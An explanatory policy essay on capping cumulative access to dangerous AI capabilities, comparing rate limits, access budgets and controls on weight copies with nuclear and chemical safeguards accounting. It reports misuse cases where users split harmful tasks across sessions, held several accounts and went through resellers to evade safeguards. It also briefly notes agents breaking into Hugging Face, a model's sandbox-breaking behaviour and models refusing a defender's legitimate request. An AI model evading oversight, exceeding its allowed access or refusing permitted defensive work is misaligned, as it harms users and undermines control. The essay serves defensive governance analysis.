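# Limiting cumulative access to hazardous AI capabilities over time

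## What it means to limit access in total

Some AI models can give substantial help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Developers mostly control this help one request at a time, by having the model refuse a question or a filter block the answer. Limiting cumulative access means capping the total. The cap might apply to how much help one person or group can get over all the time they use a model, or to how many copies of the model exist for anyone to run. Nuclear safeguards are a precedent, since inspectors account for material by the kilogram, but the approach may not carry over. Nuclear material is scarce and reactors use it up, while people can copy software for almost nothing and nobody can take back what a user has learned.

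### Weights, services and hazardous capabilities

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models and sell access through a service. The customer sends text, and the provider runs the model and returns an answer. Anthropic sells access to Claude Fable 5.2, which it released in November 2026, this way. It charges $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens, according to Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched*.

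A provider that sells access to a model as a service keeps control over what each customer can do with it. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 run on the same model but have different safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In Fable, classifiers (programs that sort requests into acceptable and dangerous) block tasks such as writing exploits, along with most biology research. Organisations have to apply to use Mythos. Access to a service can also end entirely. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, the limits on Fable ended after Anthropic added classifiers, and Mythos returned for a smaller group of users. Someone with their own copy of the weights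 could run the model without the classifiers, and the provider couldn't cut off their access.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so no provider can refuse a user's requests, count them or cut the user off. This can help defenders. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models in its defence, but they refused, so it turned to an open-source Chinese model. Attackers whose requests are refused can also switch to an open-weight model.

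A hazardous capability is a model's ability to give substantial help with serious harm, and developers now report such capabilities in their own products. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the model a lower rating of High for biology and chemistry, which covers meaningful help to novices in creating known threats. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic similarly judged that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one, a conclusion the company holds "with some uncertainty".

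Whether a capability matters depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with the other means available. Uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic had teams work through research scenarios with Mythos 5.2, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. In that scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier Anthropic model. These figures come from Anthropic's own assessment, quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, and rest on participants' impressions and graders' estimates. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

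### Rate limits and access budgets

An access budget caps one party's total use, whereas a rate limit caps use per unit of time and refills each period. With a budget of *B* requests, a customer can make at most *B* requests over any length of time. With a rate limit of *r* requests a day, the customer can make *rT* requests over *T* days, a total that grows for as long as they keep the account. For example, a limit of 100 requests a day allows 36,500 requests in a year. People tend to confuse the two because a low rate limit feels strict.

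So a rate limit bounds speed, which is a large part of the danger in some attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an account of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes criminals who went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Slowing such an attack gives the victim and the provider time to notice it.

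Other projects are slow anyway. The same account covers a researcher who spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, and who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Anthropic doesn't give an exact number, but suppose it was 3,000 messages over 30 days. A limit of 100 a day, spread evenly, would not have stopped a single one of them. An access budget of 500 would have run out on the fifth day. (It might not have prevented much in this instance. The researcher was using two of Anthropic's weaker models, and the company judged the help to be mainly clerical.)

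OpenAI's list of protections against cyber misuse of Astra does not include a cap on a customer's total use. OpenAI relies on the model's refusals, classifiers, detection after the fact, and limits on who gets the advanced functions. A total cap is unattractive to a provider partly because honest customers also need a lot of answers, and in security work they may need more than attackers do.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist model, to approved researchers in November 2026. OpenAI used it to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system kernel, according to PCQuest's *GPT-6 Cyber shows how AI is changing vulnerability research* (2026). The Linux bug hunt cost $1.2 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. That is roughly $1,270 per flaw. These particular flaws give more power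 to someone who already has some access to a machine, so an attacker would need another way in first. After that, the attacker might need only one or two of the flaws, while the defender wants to find all 948, so any single budget large enough for the defender is far too large to stop the attacker. Budgets could only work here if they differed between customers, which would require the provider to know who its customers are.

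### Why the total matters

Even judging each request well can miss serious misuse, which usually takes many steps, most of which look ordinary. This is the main reason to limit total access despite the burden on honest users. Anthropic found a group in Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group hid what the software was for and split the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all, and the group got as far as test-firing a guided rocket, though the test appears to have failed.

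In another of Anthropic's cases, a Russia-based buyer used Claude to obtain goods with both civilian and military uses. The buyer's requests involved price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, and Anthropic described each one as "individually mundane". A filter that checks a single request for a quote has no grounds to block it, because the harm comes from the requests taken together. Researchers use the term "decomposition" for splitting a harmful task in this way.

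Totals also matter because attackers can try repeatedly. When OpenAI tests Astra against attackers who adjust their approach as they go, it allows them *n* attempts and counts the defence as successful only if every attempt fails. That is the right standard for dangerous information, since one good answer may be all the attacker wants. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

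OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into cyber misuse. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p* = 8.5%, the chance of at least one success would be 59% in ten attempts and 93% in thirty. These figures don't measure Astra's real security, because attempts by one person are rarely independent and OpenAI runs classifiers behind the model's refusals. But they show why a refusal rate that looks high for one request can be poor protection against a patient user, and why a cap on attempts (or a ban after the first few) adds protection that a better filter does not.

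### What to count

A cap needs a unit. There are three plausible candidates, and each is meant to prevent a different harm.

**Answers a user has received.** Counting answers is meant to stop someone from assembling dangerous knowledge or working software bit by bit. But some answers help far more than others. One customer of an unauthorised reseller had Anthropic's Opus 5 model draft an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The bird flu researcher's thousands of messages produced mostly clerical help. A count of messages would wrongly rank the researcher as the greater concern, so a useful count would have to weight answers by what they reveal.

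A limit on total access would also have to come early. The Yemeni group had already built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude. Banning the accounts stopped the group from getting more answers through them, but the group kept the toolkit.

**Copies of the weights in existence.** Uncontrolled copies allow use that no one can see or stop. Someone with a copy can ask as many questions as their computers can handle, and can try to remove whatever caution the developer trained into the model. Some security researchers already complain, in TechCrunch reporting relayed by The Vanguard USA, that limits on OpenAI's tools leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The relevant measure is how many copies are outside anyone's control. For a hazardous model, any number above zero is worrying, because one copy can become a thousand. Counting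 copies is pointless once the weights have been openly released.

**The time for which someone has had access** is the least discussed of the three and probably the easiest to enforce on a service, since an account can expire. Limiting it hinders projects that need the model repeatedly. Within hours of the failed rocket test, the Yemeni group returned to ask Claude what had gone wrong. Under a limit on answers, a careful user can save some for that moment, but a user whose access has ended can't come back with new results. Time also matters to defenders, who can use a head start to repair their systems before attackers get the same tools. Time limits don't stop quick tasks, so a one-week limit would have made no difference to a grant application that took an hour.

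One kind of cap is a poor substitute for another. If a copy of the weights leaks, limits on answers and time no longer restrict whoever has it. Limits on answers also have a gap of their own, because a provider can count only the answers it gives. Anthropic found a China-based researcher who used Claude alongside a model on an internal network while building targeting software, and a reseller that sent a competitor's model the questions Claude would refuse. In both cases, the user's total was larger than any one company could see.

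### Whom the limit has to bind

A provider can most easily limit customers who use its service, because every request passes through its systems, where it can count requests, slow them down or stop answering. But the provider counts by account, and an account doesn't always correspond to one customer. The reseller behind the orthopoxvirus application served more than a dozen unrelated customers through what looked like one user, and exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days. A budget on that account would have covered all of those customers together. One group can also hold several accounts. A small Russia-based team building software for attack drones had nine, and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Bans have the same problem because they also apply to accounts. After Anthropic shut down one reseller platform in May 2026, the operator was back within days, and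 within weeks was working from subscriptions under new identities.

Total access is harder to limit when an organisation holds the weights under licence. The organisation might be a government agency or a hospital that cannot send its data to an outside company and so runs the model on its own machines. The developer can cap the number of queries, the number of copies or the length of the licence in the contract, but it no longer sees the requests. It has to trust the organisation's records, send auditors, or rely on hardware that counts usage. Even an honest licensee is one more place from which someone can steal the weights.

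A thief has not agreed to any terms, and how far a provider can still limit the thief's access depends on what the thief stole. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole a company's API key, the credential that lets software use a model through the provider's service, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Because they were in effect using the company's account, the provider could still see their requests, a budget on the account would have applied to them, and cancelling the key would have ended their access.

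If someone steals a model's weights, no provider can see their requests or end their access, so the developer's protections have to be in place before the theft. OpenAI has tightened the controls on who can access Astra's checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) and encrypted them, so that a stolen file would be useless without the decryption key.

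## How cumulative limits work for nuclear and chemical material

Nuclear safeguards limit how much plutonium a country can remove from peaceful use without being noticed, not how much it may own. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. The limit is cumulative because a country that removes 1 kg in January and another in June has 2 kg.

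### How much, and how soon

The IAEA measures missing material against the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) sets this at 8 kg for plutonium. For high-enriched uranium, which contains at least 20% uranium-235, it is 25 kg of that isotope. These figures are not critical masses, because they allow for the material that bomb-makers would unavoidably lose in processing. Low-enriched uranium would need further enrichment before use in a weapon, and its significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235.

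Inspectors also have to detect a loss early enough to act. The time they have depends on the conversion time, which is how long a country would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA estimates this time by assuming that the country has already built the necessary plants, tested the processes and finished the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary gives corresponding goals for how soon inspectors should detect a sudden diversion, and these goals determine how often inspectors visit.

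| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, uranium-233 or high-enriched uranium, not irradiated | 8 kg of plutonium or uranium-233; 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as oxides, other compounds or scrap | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3–12 months | One year |
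| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months | One year |

The agency may allow itself more time in countries where it has concluded there are no undeclared nuclear activities. Elsewhere the goals roughly follow the conversion times, with one exception. A country that diverted plutonium metal could finish the parts in 7 to 10 days, but the goal is a month, so inspectors could meet it and still detect the diversion about three weeks after the parts were finished.

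### Keeping the books

A plant operator divides the site into material balance areas, zones in which it can measure everything that enters, leaves and stays. The operator records each receipt and shipment and periodically measures the stock, usually once a year. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is the difference between what the books show and what the operator measures:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

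Suppose an area opens the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 700 kg and ships 680 kg. The books then show 520 kg. If the operator measures 515 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 5 kg. Somebody may have taken the 5 kg, but it may also be stuck in pipes and filters, or a clerk may have made a mistake or the scales may be slightly inaccurate.

Inspectors repeat part of this work themselves. They compare the plant's records with the reports that the country sends to Vienna, and they measure a random sample of containers. The sample size comes from a formula in the IAEA glossary:

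*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*D*))

Here *N* is the number of containers, *β* is the risk inspectors will accept of missing a diversion, and *D* is the smallest number of containers someone would have to tamper with to get the amount inspectors are concerned about. For example, suppose a store has 200 cans holding 2 kg of plutonium each. Getting 8 kg means emptying at least four cans. To have a 90% chance of picking at least one of the four, inspectors have to check 88 cans.

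A more patient thief might instead take 100 g from each of 80 cans. A random sample of six would then have about a 96% chance of including at least one of those cans, but the inspector would have to notice that it was 5% short. That takes a precise measurement, whereas a quick one is enough to detect an empty can. Inspection plans therefore mix many rough checks with a few careful ones.

In both of these cases the records are false, because they still show the full amount in each can. The thief can instead keep the records accurate and let the loss appear as MUF, hoping it passes for measurement error. The agency calls this "diversion into MUF". It doesn't work at a typical power reactor, where the fuel sits in sealed assemblies that inspectors can count and the MUF should be zero. But plants that handle powders and liquids nearly always have some MUF.

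### Measurement error at a large plant

The hardest case is a large reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium. The IAEA expects a relative error of 1% when such a plant closes its plutonium balance, a figure it set from operating experience in the 1970s.

If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 1% gives the yearly material unaccounted for (MUF) a standard error of 80 kg. If nothing is missing, the MUF will vary around zero and exceed 132 kg (1.645 standard errors) in 5% of years. Inspectors who accept a 5% false-alarm rate would therefore set the alarm at 132 kg.

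A real loss of 132 kg would set off this alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to lower the measured loss as to raise it. A loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors above the alarm level to be detected with 95% probability. The total is about 3.3 standard errors, or 264 kg, which is 33 significant quantities.

A loss of 8 kg is a tenth of a standard error, so it would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%. Inspectors could make the test more sensitive by setting the alarm at 8 kg. They would then catch an 8 kg loss half the time, but they would also get a false alarm in 46% of the years when nothing was taken.

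### Sudden losses and slow ones

Someone who wants 8 kg can take it all at once, which the agency calls an abrupt diversion, or in many small amounts. The agency calls it a protracted diversion if the small amounts add up to a significant quantity within one balance period, the time between two measurements of the stock.

That definition has a weakness similar to a rate limit's. A country that took 7 kg a year would stay below the 8 kg threshold in every yearly balance but have 14 kg after two years. To look for this, the agency also adds up the MUF over several periods and checks for trends.

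Abrupt diversion is easier to detect because the plant can balance its material accounts more often. In the illustrative plant, a monthly balance would cover about 667 kg, and 1% of that is 6.7 kg. But with a 5% false-alarm rate each month, 46% of years without diversion would include at least one false alarm. To keep the rate at 5% for the whole year, inspectors would need to raise the monthly alarm level to about 17.5 kg.

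With monthly balances, a thief who took 30 kg in one month would set off the alarm 97% of the time, compared with about 10% with a single yearly balance. But if the thief took the same amount at 2.5 kg a month, the chance of any alarm during the year would be only 14%. Judging each request to an AI model separately has the same weakness.

The natural response is to add the months together, but how well this works depends on the kind of error. Random errors vary from one measurement to the next and partly cancel. If all the errors were random and independent, the standard error for the year would be 23 kg, and a test on the yearly total would detect the 30 kg loss 36% of the time, however the thief spread it out. Systematic errors, such as those from a badly calibrated instrument, push every result in the same direction. If all the errors were systematic, the error for the year would again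 be 80 kg, and taking more readings with the same instrument would not reduce it.

Frequent balances are also hard to carry out. An operator can weigh finished plutonium in a store, but a running plant has material spread through its tanks and columns. In what the agency calls near-real-time accountancy, the operator calculates balances without waiting for the yearly stock-taking. It keeps detailed, continually updated records and estimates the contents of any equipment it cannot measure, along with the uncertainty of each estimate.

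### What the cumulative tests add up

A series of material balances allows more sophisticated tests than a single yearly balance. *Statistical Near-Real-Time Accountancy Procedures Applied to AGNS Minirun Data Using PROSA* (Beedgen, 1988) describes several tests from a computer program for analysing plant data. Each test shows after every balance whether the result warrants an alarm. Simulations set the alarm levels so that the false-alarm rate for the whole series stays at a chosen value, such as 5%.

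The simplest test adds up the material unaccounted for (MUF) from the first balance onwards and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit that depends on the sum's standard error at that point. The test works well for a steady loss that began at the start, because the small amounts accumulate. It is poor at detecting a loss late in the series, because by then the sum also contains the measurement errors of all the earlier balances.

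Page's test deals with part of this problem by resetting. It first subtracts from each balance the value that the earlier balances would predict, which leaves a residual *r*. It then updates a running score *S*, which starts at zero:

*Sᵢ* = max(0, *Sᵢ*₋₁ + *rᵢ* − *k*)

The constant *k* allows for ordinary variation, and the alarm sounds when *S* rises above a second constant, *h*. (A mirror-image score tracks unexplained gains.) Suppose that *k* is 0.5 and *h* is 3, and that six balances in a row give residuals of 0.2, −0.8, 1.4, 1.1, 1.6 and 1.3 standard errors. The score stays at zero for the first two balances and then rises to 0.9, 1.5, 2.6 and 3.4, so the alarm sounds at the sixth balance, even though no single residual was large enough to look suspicious.

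The score in Page's test can't fall below zero, so apparent gains in earlier balances can't build up and offset later thefts, as they would in a plain cumulative sum. This makes the test better suited to detecting a loss that begins partway through and continues.

The GeMUF test is meant to detect large, sudden losses. It combines the squares of the balances, after adjusting for their errors and for how those errors are related. Squaring gives extra weight to big deviations, so one balance that is off by three standard errors contributes nine, while three balances that are each off by one standard error contribute three in total. The test is therefore weak against small, regular thefts.

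Each pattern of loss has one test that is mathematically best for detecting it, but inspectors don't know the pattern in advance. The thief chooses it, and may know which tests the inspectors use. This is a reason to run several tests together, and to care more about how each test performs against the pattern it detects worst than about its average performance.

### Results for reprocessing plants

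The choice of test can matter a lot. *Present and Future Aspects of PROSA* (Beedgen, 1987) simulated 23 balances for a model plant that reprocesses 500 tonnes of fuel a year. The worst case for the cumulative-sum test is a loss that falls entirely in the last balance. When that loss was 30 kg of plutonium, nearly four significant quantities, the test had only about an 11% chance of detecting it. The GeMUF test, which is meant for sudden losses of this size, clearly raised the alarm on the same simulated data, but this was one simulated series and not a measured detection rate.

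The tests also depend on knowing how large the measurement errors are. In another simulation, Beedgen told the program that the error on material entering the plant was 0.3% when it was really 1%. Page's test and the cumulative test both signalled a loss although nothing was missing. The alarms stopped once he entered the correct figure. If an operator overstated the plant's errors, the alarm levels would rise and more material could disappear without triggering an alarm.

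Real plant data are messier. Beedgen analysed a week of trial operation with uranium at a reprocessing plant in Barnwell in May 1981. He calculated a material balance every five hours for four columns, tall vessels that separate materials in solution. About 30 kg of uranium passed through them between balances, and the standard error of one balance was about 8 kg because the columns' contents were so hard to measure.

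The Barnwell errors were also partly systematic, so even balances far apart in time had a correlation of 0.277. On those figures, the standard error for all 19 balances together is about 81 kg, or around 14% of the 570 kg that passed through. It would have been 35 kg if the errors had been independent. Frequent balances would have helped to detect a sudden loss but would have done little to detect a slow one.

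One of the four tests that Beedgen applied to the Barnwell data raised an alarm at the eighth balance. The alarm disappeared after he averaged the hourly readings and corrected errors in the measurements of one column. Such corrections are legitimate, and finding faulty measurements is one of the program's uses. But an operator hiding a theft could also remove an alarm by correcting the data, so inspectors need a way to check corrections for themselves.

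Critics conclude that material accounting cannot meet the agency's goals at large plants. A 2014 report from the Strategic Studies Institute of the US Army War College argued that large discrepancies had kept occurring at inspected plants despite better monitoring since 1990. It added that nobody can rule out theft until they find the cause, which may require dismantling and cleaning out the plant. In 2005, the Sellafield site in Britain had 29.6 kg of plutonium unaccounted for. The UK Atomic Energy Authority replied that its figures were within international standards for that type of plant and that nothing suggested a real loss.

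A discrepancy of 29.6 kg can be normal for a plant of Sellafield's size, even though it is more than three significant quantities. The IAEA accepts that the chance of detecting diversion into material unaccounted for (MUF) is low where a plant's stocks or throughput are very large.

The usual reply is that inspectors check more than the books. The IAEA's 2019 guide to designing reprocessing plants describes the other measures. Seals show whether someone has opened a container or hatch, cameras record movement, and unattended radiation detectors track material through the plant. Inspectors can also monitor operating data such as pressure and temperature. During and after construction, they walk through the building and look for features that aren't on the plans.

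Seals and cameras help, especially with material that stays put. If inspectors have measured and sealed a can, and the seal is intact at the next visit, they don't have to measure the can again. A thief would have to defeat the seal or the camera as well as hide the loss in the accounts. Islam, Johnson and Sellinschegg write in *Meeting Timeliness Requirements in Reprocessing Plants* that checking the spent fuel pond and the plutonium store is relatively simple, while the sections through which material flows need methods developed for the individual plant. Inspectors have used near-real-time accountancy for those sections since late 1990.

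The reply is less convincing for a slow diversion by the operator of a running plant. Cameras can record someone opening a valve, but operators open valves routinely, and the footage can't show whether the flow contained 1% less plutonium than the records state. The agency's rules treat accounting as the fundamental measure, with seals and cameras as complements. At a large plant, inspectors have to rely on seals and cameras for much of the detection, and their probability of detecting a diversion is harder to estimate.

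Accounting covers only recorded material, so better measurement at a known plant can't reveal material that was never recorded. In the 1990s, after the discovery of undeclared material and activities in some countries that had agreed to full inspections, the agency began to look at a country's nuclear programme as a whole. Countries can now accept an additional protocol that requires them to provide more information and gives inspectors wider access.

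### The one-tonne limits on chemical weapons agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, caps how much a country may have of the chemicals in its Schedule 1. This schedule lists the chemicals of greatest concern, including the nerve agents sarin and VX, sulphur mustard and the toxin ricin. Countries may make and keep these chemicals for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as testing gas masks, but only in amounts that those purposes justify.

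A country may also hold no more than a total of one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals at any time, and may acquire no more than one tonne in any year, whether by making them, importing them or withdrawing them from old weapons stocks.

Each limit prevents something the other would allow. With only the yearly limit, a country could save up one tonne a year and have ten tonnes after a decade. With only the limit on stocks, it could run a large factory continuously as long as it kept using or destroying the product, and the factory would be ready if the country decided to break the treaty. The Convention also bars a country's main facility for these chemicals from using reaction vessels larger than 100 litres or production lines set up for continuous operation.

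Even together, the two limits don't cap a country's total use. A country that used 900 kg a year for protective testing could go through nine tonnes in a decade without breaking either limit. In the terms used for AI services, it has a rate limit and a limit on what it may hold, but no access budget. This works because testing uses up the chemical, so a country that keeps to the limits never has more than one tonne available for a weapon, however much it used in earlier years.

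The one-tonne limit is there to stop states from building military stockpiles, whereas the 8 kg figure for plutonium is meant to mark the approach to a first bomb. Amounts far below a tonne can still be deadly. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with a few litres of impure sarin. Preventing small attacks is left to other controls, such as the rule that a facility making more than 100 g a year for research needs its government's approval.

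### What the limits rely on

All of this accounting assumes that material is conserved, meaning that it doesn't appear or disappear without a cause that someone can record. Plutonium isn't strictly conserved, because reactors create it and use it up, and half of any amount of the isotope plutonium-241 decays in about 14 years. But operators can calculate and record these changes, and the agency can close the account when material has been consumed or diluted beyond practical recovery.

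Conservation also helps inspectors catch cheating between sites. A country that has diverted material from one plant might borrow some from another during an inspection, so that inspectors count the same plutonium twice. The agency counters this by inspecting both plants at the same time, since the material can't be in two places at once.

Stealing nuclear or chemical material also leaves less of it behind. At a reprocessing plant, the missing amount may be smaller than the measurement error, but better instruments would make it easier to detect. Copying a model's weights, by contrast, leaves the original file unchanged. The Barnwell columns show how much detecting theft depends on being able to measure the material that remains.

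Inspectors also need a threshold for how much missing plutonium matters, because the formula for sampling cans depends on it. The threshold lets them ignore the loss of a few grams and concentrate on amounts that a country could use in a bomb. The threshold is less clear for chemicals, and there is almost none for living pathogens because they can multiply from a small sample, so controls on pathogens include screening orders for synthetic DNA.

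Finally, production has to be slow enough for inspections to keep up. A yearly check of low-enriched uranium is reasonable because turning it into bomb parts would take 3 to 12 months, even with the necessary plants already built. Plutonium metal would take only 7 to 10 days, so even a monthly check is too slow, and inspectors rely on seals and cameras to learn sooner if someone has moved it.

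## What changes when the hazard can be copied

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory can't reveal a theft. If a developer accounted for its weights the way a plant accounts for its plutonium, the material unaccounted for after a theft would be zero.

More accurate measurement can reveal a diversion at a reprocessing plant, but it would not reveal copying. The developer has to notice the copying as it happens, or find signs of it later in records of who opened the file and how much data left the network. An inspector who misses a diversion may still find the shortfall at the yearly stock-taking, but a developer who misses the copying and has poor records will learn of it only if the copy turns up somewhere.

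### Using, sharing and deleting weights

Testing gas masks uses up nerve agent, but running a model doesn't use up its weights, so a cap on the number of copies doesn't limit their total use. Running a model takes electricity and time on chips, which limits how many answers a holder can get in a day. Scarce hardware therefore acts as a rate limit rather than an access budget, because the holder can keep running the model day after day.

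Two groups that share a stolen model each have all of its weights, whereas two groups that split 8 kg of plutonium get only 4 kg each, half a significant quantity. For weights, the threshold is one complete copy. A second copy adds little to the danger because the holder of the first could have made it anyway.

An auditor cannot easily confirm that a former licensee has kept no copy of a model's weights. When a licence ends, the licensee can delete its copy and sign a statement saying so, or let an auditor watch while it wipes the disks. Watching confirms only that those disks were wiped. To rule out a backup elsewhere, the auditor would have to search every storage device the licensee might have used since the licence began, including any it never declared. A licensee that returns the weights may still have a copy, whereas a country that ships its plutonium abroad no longer has that plutonium,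 and inspectors at the destination can weigh it.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can keep a running total of access to it, because anyone who downloads a copy can pass it on. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that an open-weight model can't be recalled or patched after release, and that people can remove or forge the data showing where a copy came from. So even an investigator who found a modified copy on a server might struggle to tell which model it was.

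### Why software alone can't enforce a budget

A developer might hope to build the limit into the program, for example by shipping the weights in software that erases itself after answering 500 questions.

Cryptographers have studied the strictest version of this idea. *One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) defined a one-time program for a function *f* as one that lets the user compute *f*(*x*) for a single input *x* of their choice. The user must learn nothing about *f* beyond what *x* and *f*(*x*) reveal. A *k*-time program allows *k* inputs in the same way.

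Software alone can't achieve either, because a user can copy the program before running it and then run each copy on a different input. Running one copy changes nothing in the others, so a user with ten copies of a program limited to 500 questions gets 5,000 answers.

A program that erases itself destroys only the copy that ran, so a user who kept another copy can still run it. A hidden counter can also be bypassed. It has to be stored on the user's computer, and the user can save the state of the whole machine beforehand and restore it when the budget runs out. If the program needs permission from the developer's server to run, the server can enforce the limit, but only if the user can't remove the permission check.

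Stronger encryption doesn't help either, because the user never has to break it. Encryption protects a file from people who don't have the key. Anyone entitled to run the model needs a computer that can decrypt the weights, so that computer must hold the key or a program containing it. If the user controls the computer, they can copy the key along with the file. Most encryption rests on a computational assumption, which is a claim that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve in practice. *Quantum one-time programs* (Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila, 2012) makes the general point that such assumptions are not enough.

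The same goes for obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that users can't work out how it operates. Users can still run an obfuscated program as often as they like (Gunn and Movassagh, 2025, *Quantum One-Time Protection of any Randomized Algorithm*).

The exceptions are trivial. Broadbent and her co-authors give the example of a program that adds a secret number *a* to whatever number the user enters. A user who enters 0 gets *a* and can then work out every other sum without the program. This counts as a one-time program in the formal sense only because one run reveals the whole function. A language model is different because one answer reveals very little about how it would answer other questions.

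The laws of physics prevent anyone from copying an unknown quantum state, but Broadbent and colleagues showed that storing a program in one doesn't limit it to a single run. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, the user can reverse the computation after each run, recover the original state and use it again. Gunn and Movassagh have since proposed quantum tokens for programs whose outputs are partly random, including generative AI models. Each token would let the user run the program once.

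Their proof assumes that the obfuscation is perfect and that the output is hard to predict for every possible input. A model's answer to a yes-or-no question would be too easy to predict. The user would also need a device that can store and measure quantum states, so the scheme offers no protection for weights that people run on today's computers.

The 2008 result applies to users who have the program and full control of the machine that runs it. A provider can still enforce a budget on its own service, because its customers never receive the program. Goldwasser and her co-authors got around the problem by putting the limit in hardware, using small memory devices that each release one of two keys and then stop working.

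### Counting holders and years

A developer that can't limit what each holder does with the weights can still limit how many organisations hold them, and for how long. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 organisations hold a model's weights and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking them in any year. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%, in one year and 70% over three years.

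In general, with *N* holders, *T* years and a yearly leak probability *p*:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*NT*)

The total risk depends only on the number of holders multiplied by the number of years. Forty organisations for three years make 120 holder-years, as do ten organisations for twelve years, and the risk is 70% in both cases. A rule that allows "no more than 40 licensees" therefore has the same weakness as a rate limit, since the risk keeps growing for as long as the licences last. To keep the total risk below 10%, the developer in this example could allow ten holder-years, such as ten organisations for one year or two for five.

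Better security at each site also reduces the risk, but less than proportionally. If every organisation halved its yearly risk of a leak to 0.5%, the chance of at least one leak over 120 holder-years would fall from 70% to 45%.

Real holders differ in how careful they are, and their leaks are not independent. If they all run the same server software, one flaw could expose them all at once. Leaks would then tend to happen together, so the chance of any leak in a given year would be lower than if they were independent. In the extreme case where all 40 leak together or not at all, the yearly risk of a leak is 1%.

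Unequal care matters more in practice, because an attacker can look for the weakest holder. Suppose 39 of the organisations each have a 0.1% yearly risk of a leak and the last has a 10% risk. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 13.4%, compared with 3.8% without the careless organisation. A developer that could inspect its licensees would reduce the risk more by dropping that organisation than by halving the length of every licence.

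For model weights, the chance of any leak is a better measure of risk than the expected number of leaks, because the first leak causes most of the harm. That chance matters little once someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model. For plutonium, the expected loss is more useful, because each further theft would add about as much danger as the one before. If 40 stores each had a 1% yearly chance of losing 8 kg, the expected loss would be 3.2 kg a year.

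### Chips as something to count

Nuclear weapons also depend on information that spies can copy, as Soviet spies did during the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Ord's history of the period, reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), concludes that key ideas would leak even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos. Safeguards can still work after such leaks because a bomb design is useless without plutonium or enriched uranium. Model weights are likewise useless without chips, which are also physical objects.

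Several authors therefore want to count chips instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes to treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". It notes that making the chips takes an intricate supply chain, much as enrichment takes specialised plants, and cites analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used for a model and its scores on standard tests. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) also compares training a model to enriching uranium, and proposes an international agency and a chip agreement modelled on their nuclear equivalents.

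The comparison is reasonable for training the largest models. Developers need huge numbers of chips, scarce engineers and a great deal of power. The chips come mostly from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Belfield gives the example of an Amazon data centre campus that draws 960 megawatts from the nuclear power plant next to it, and argues that outsiders can detect and monitor both.

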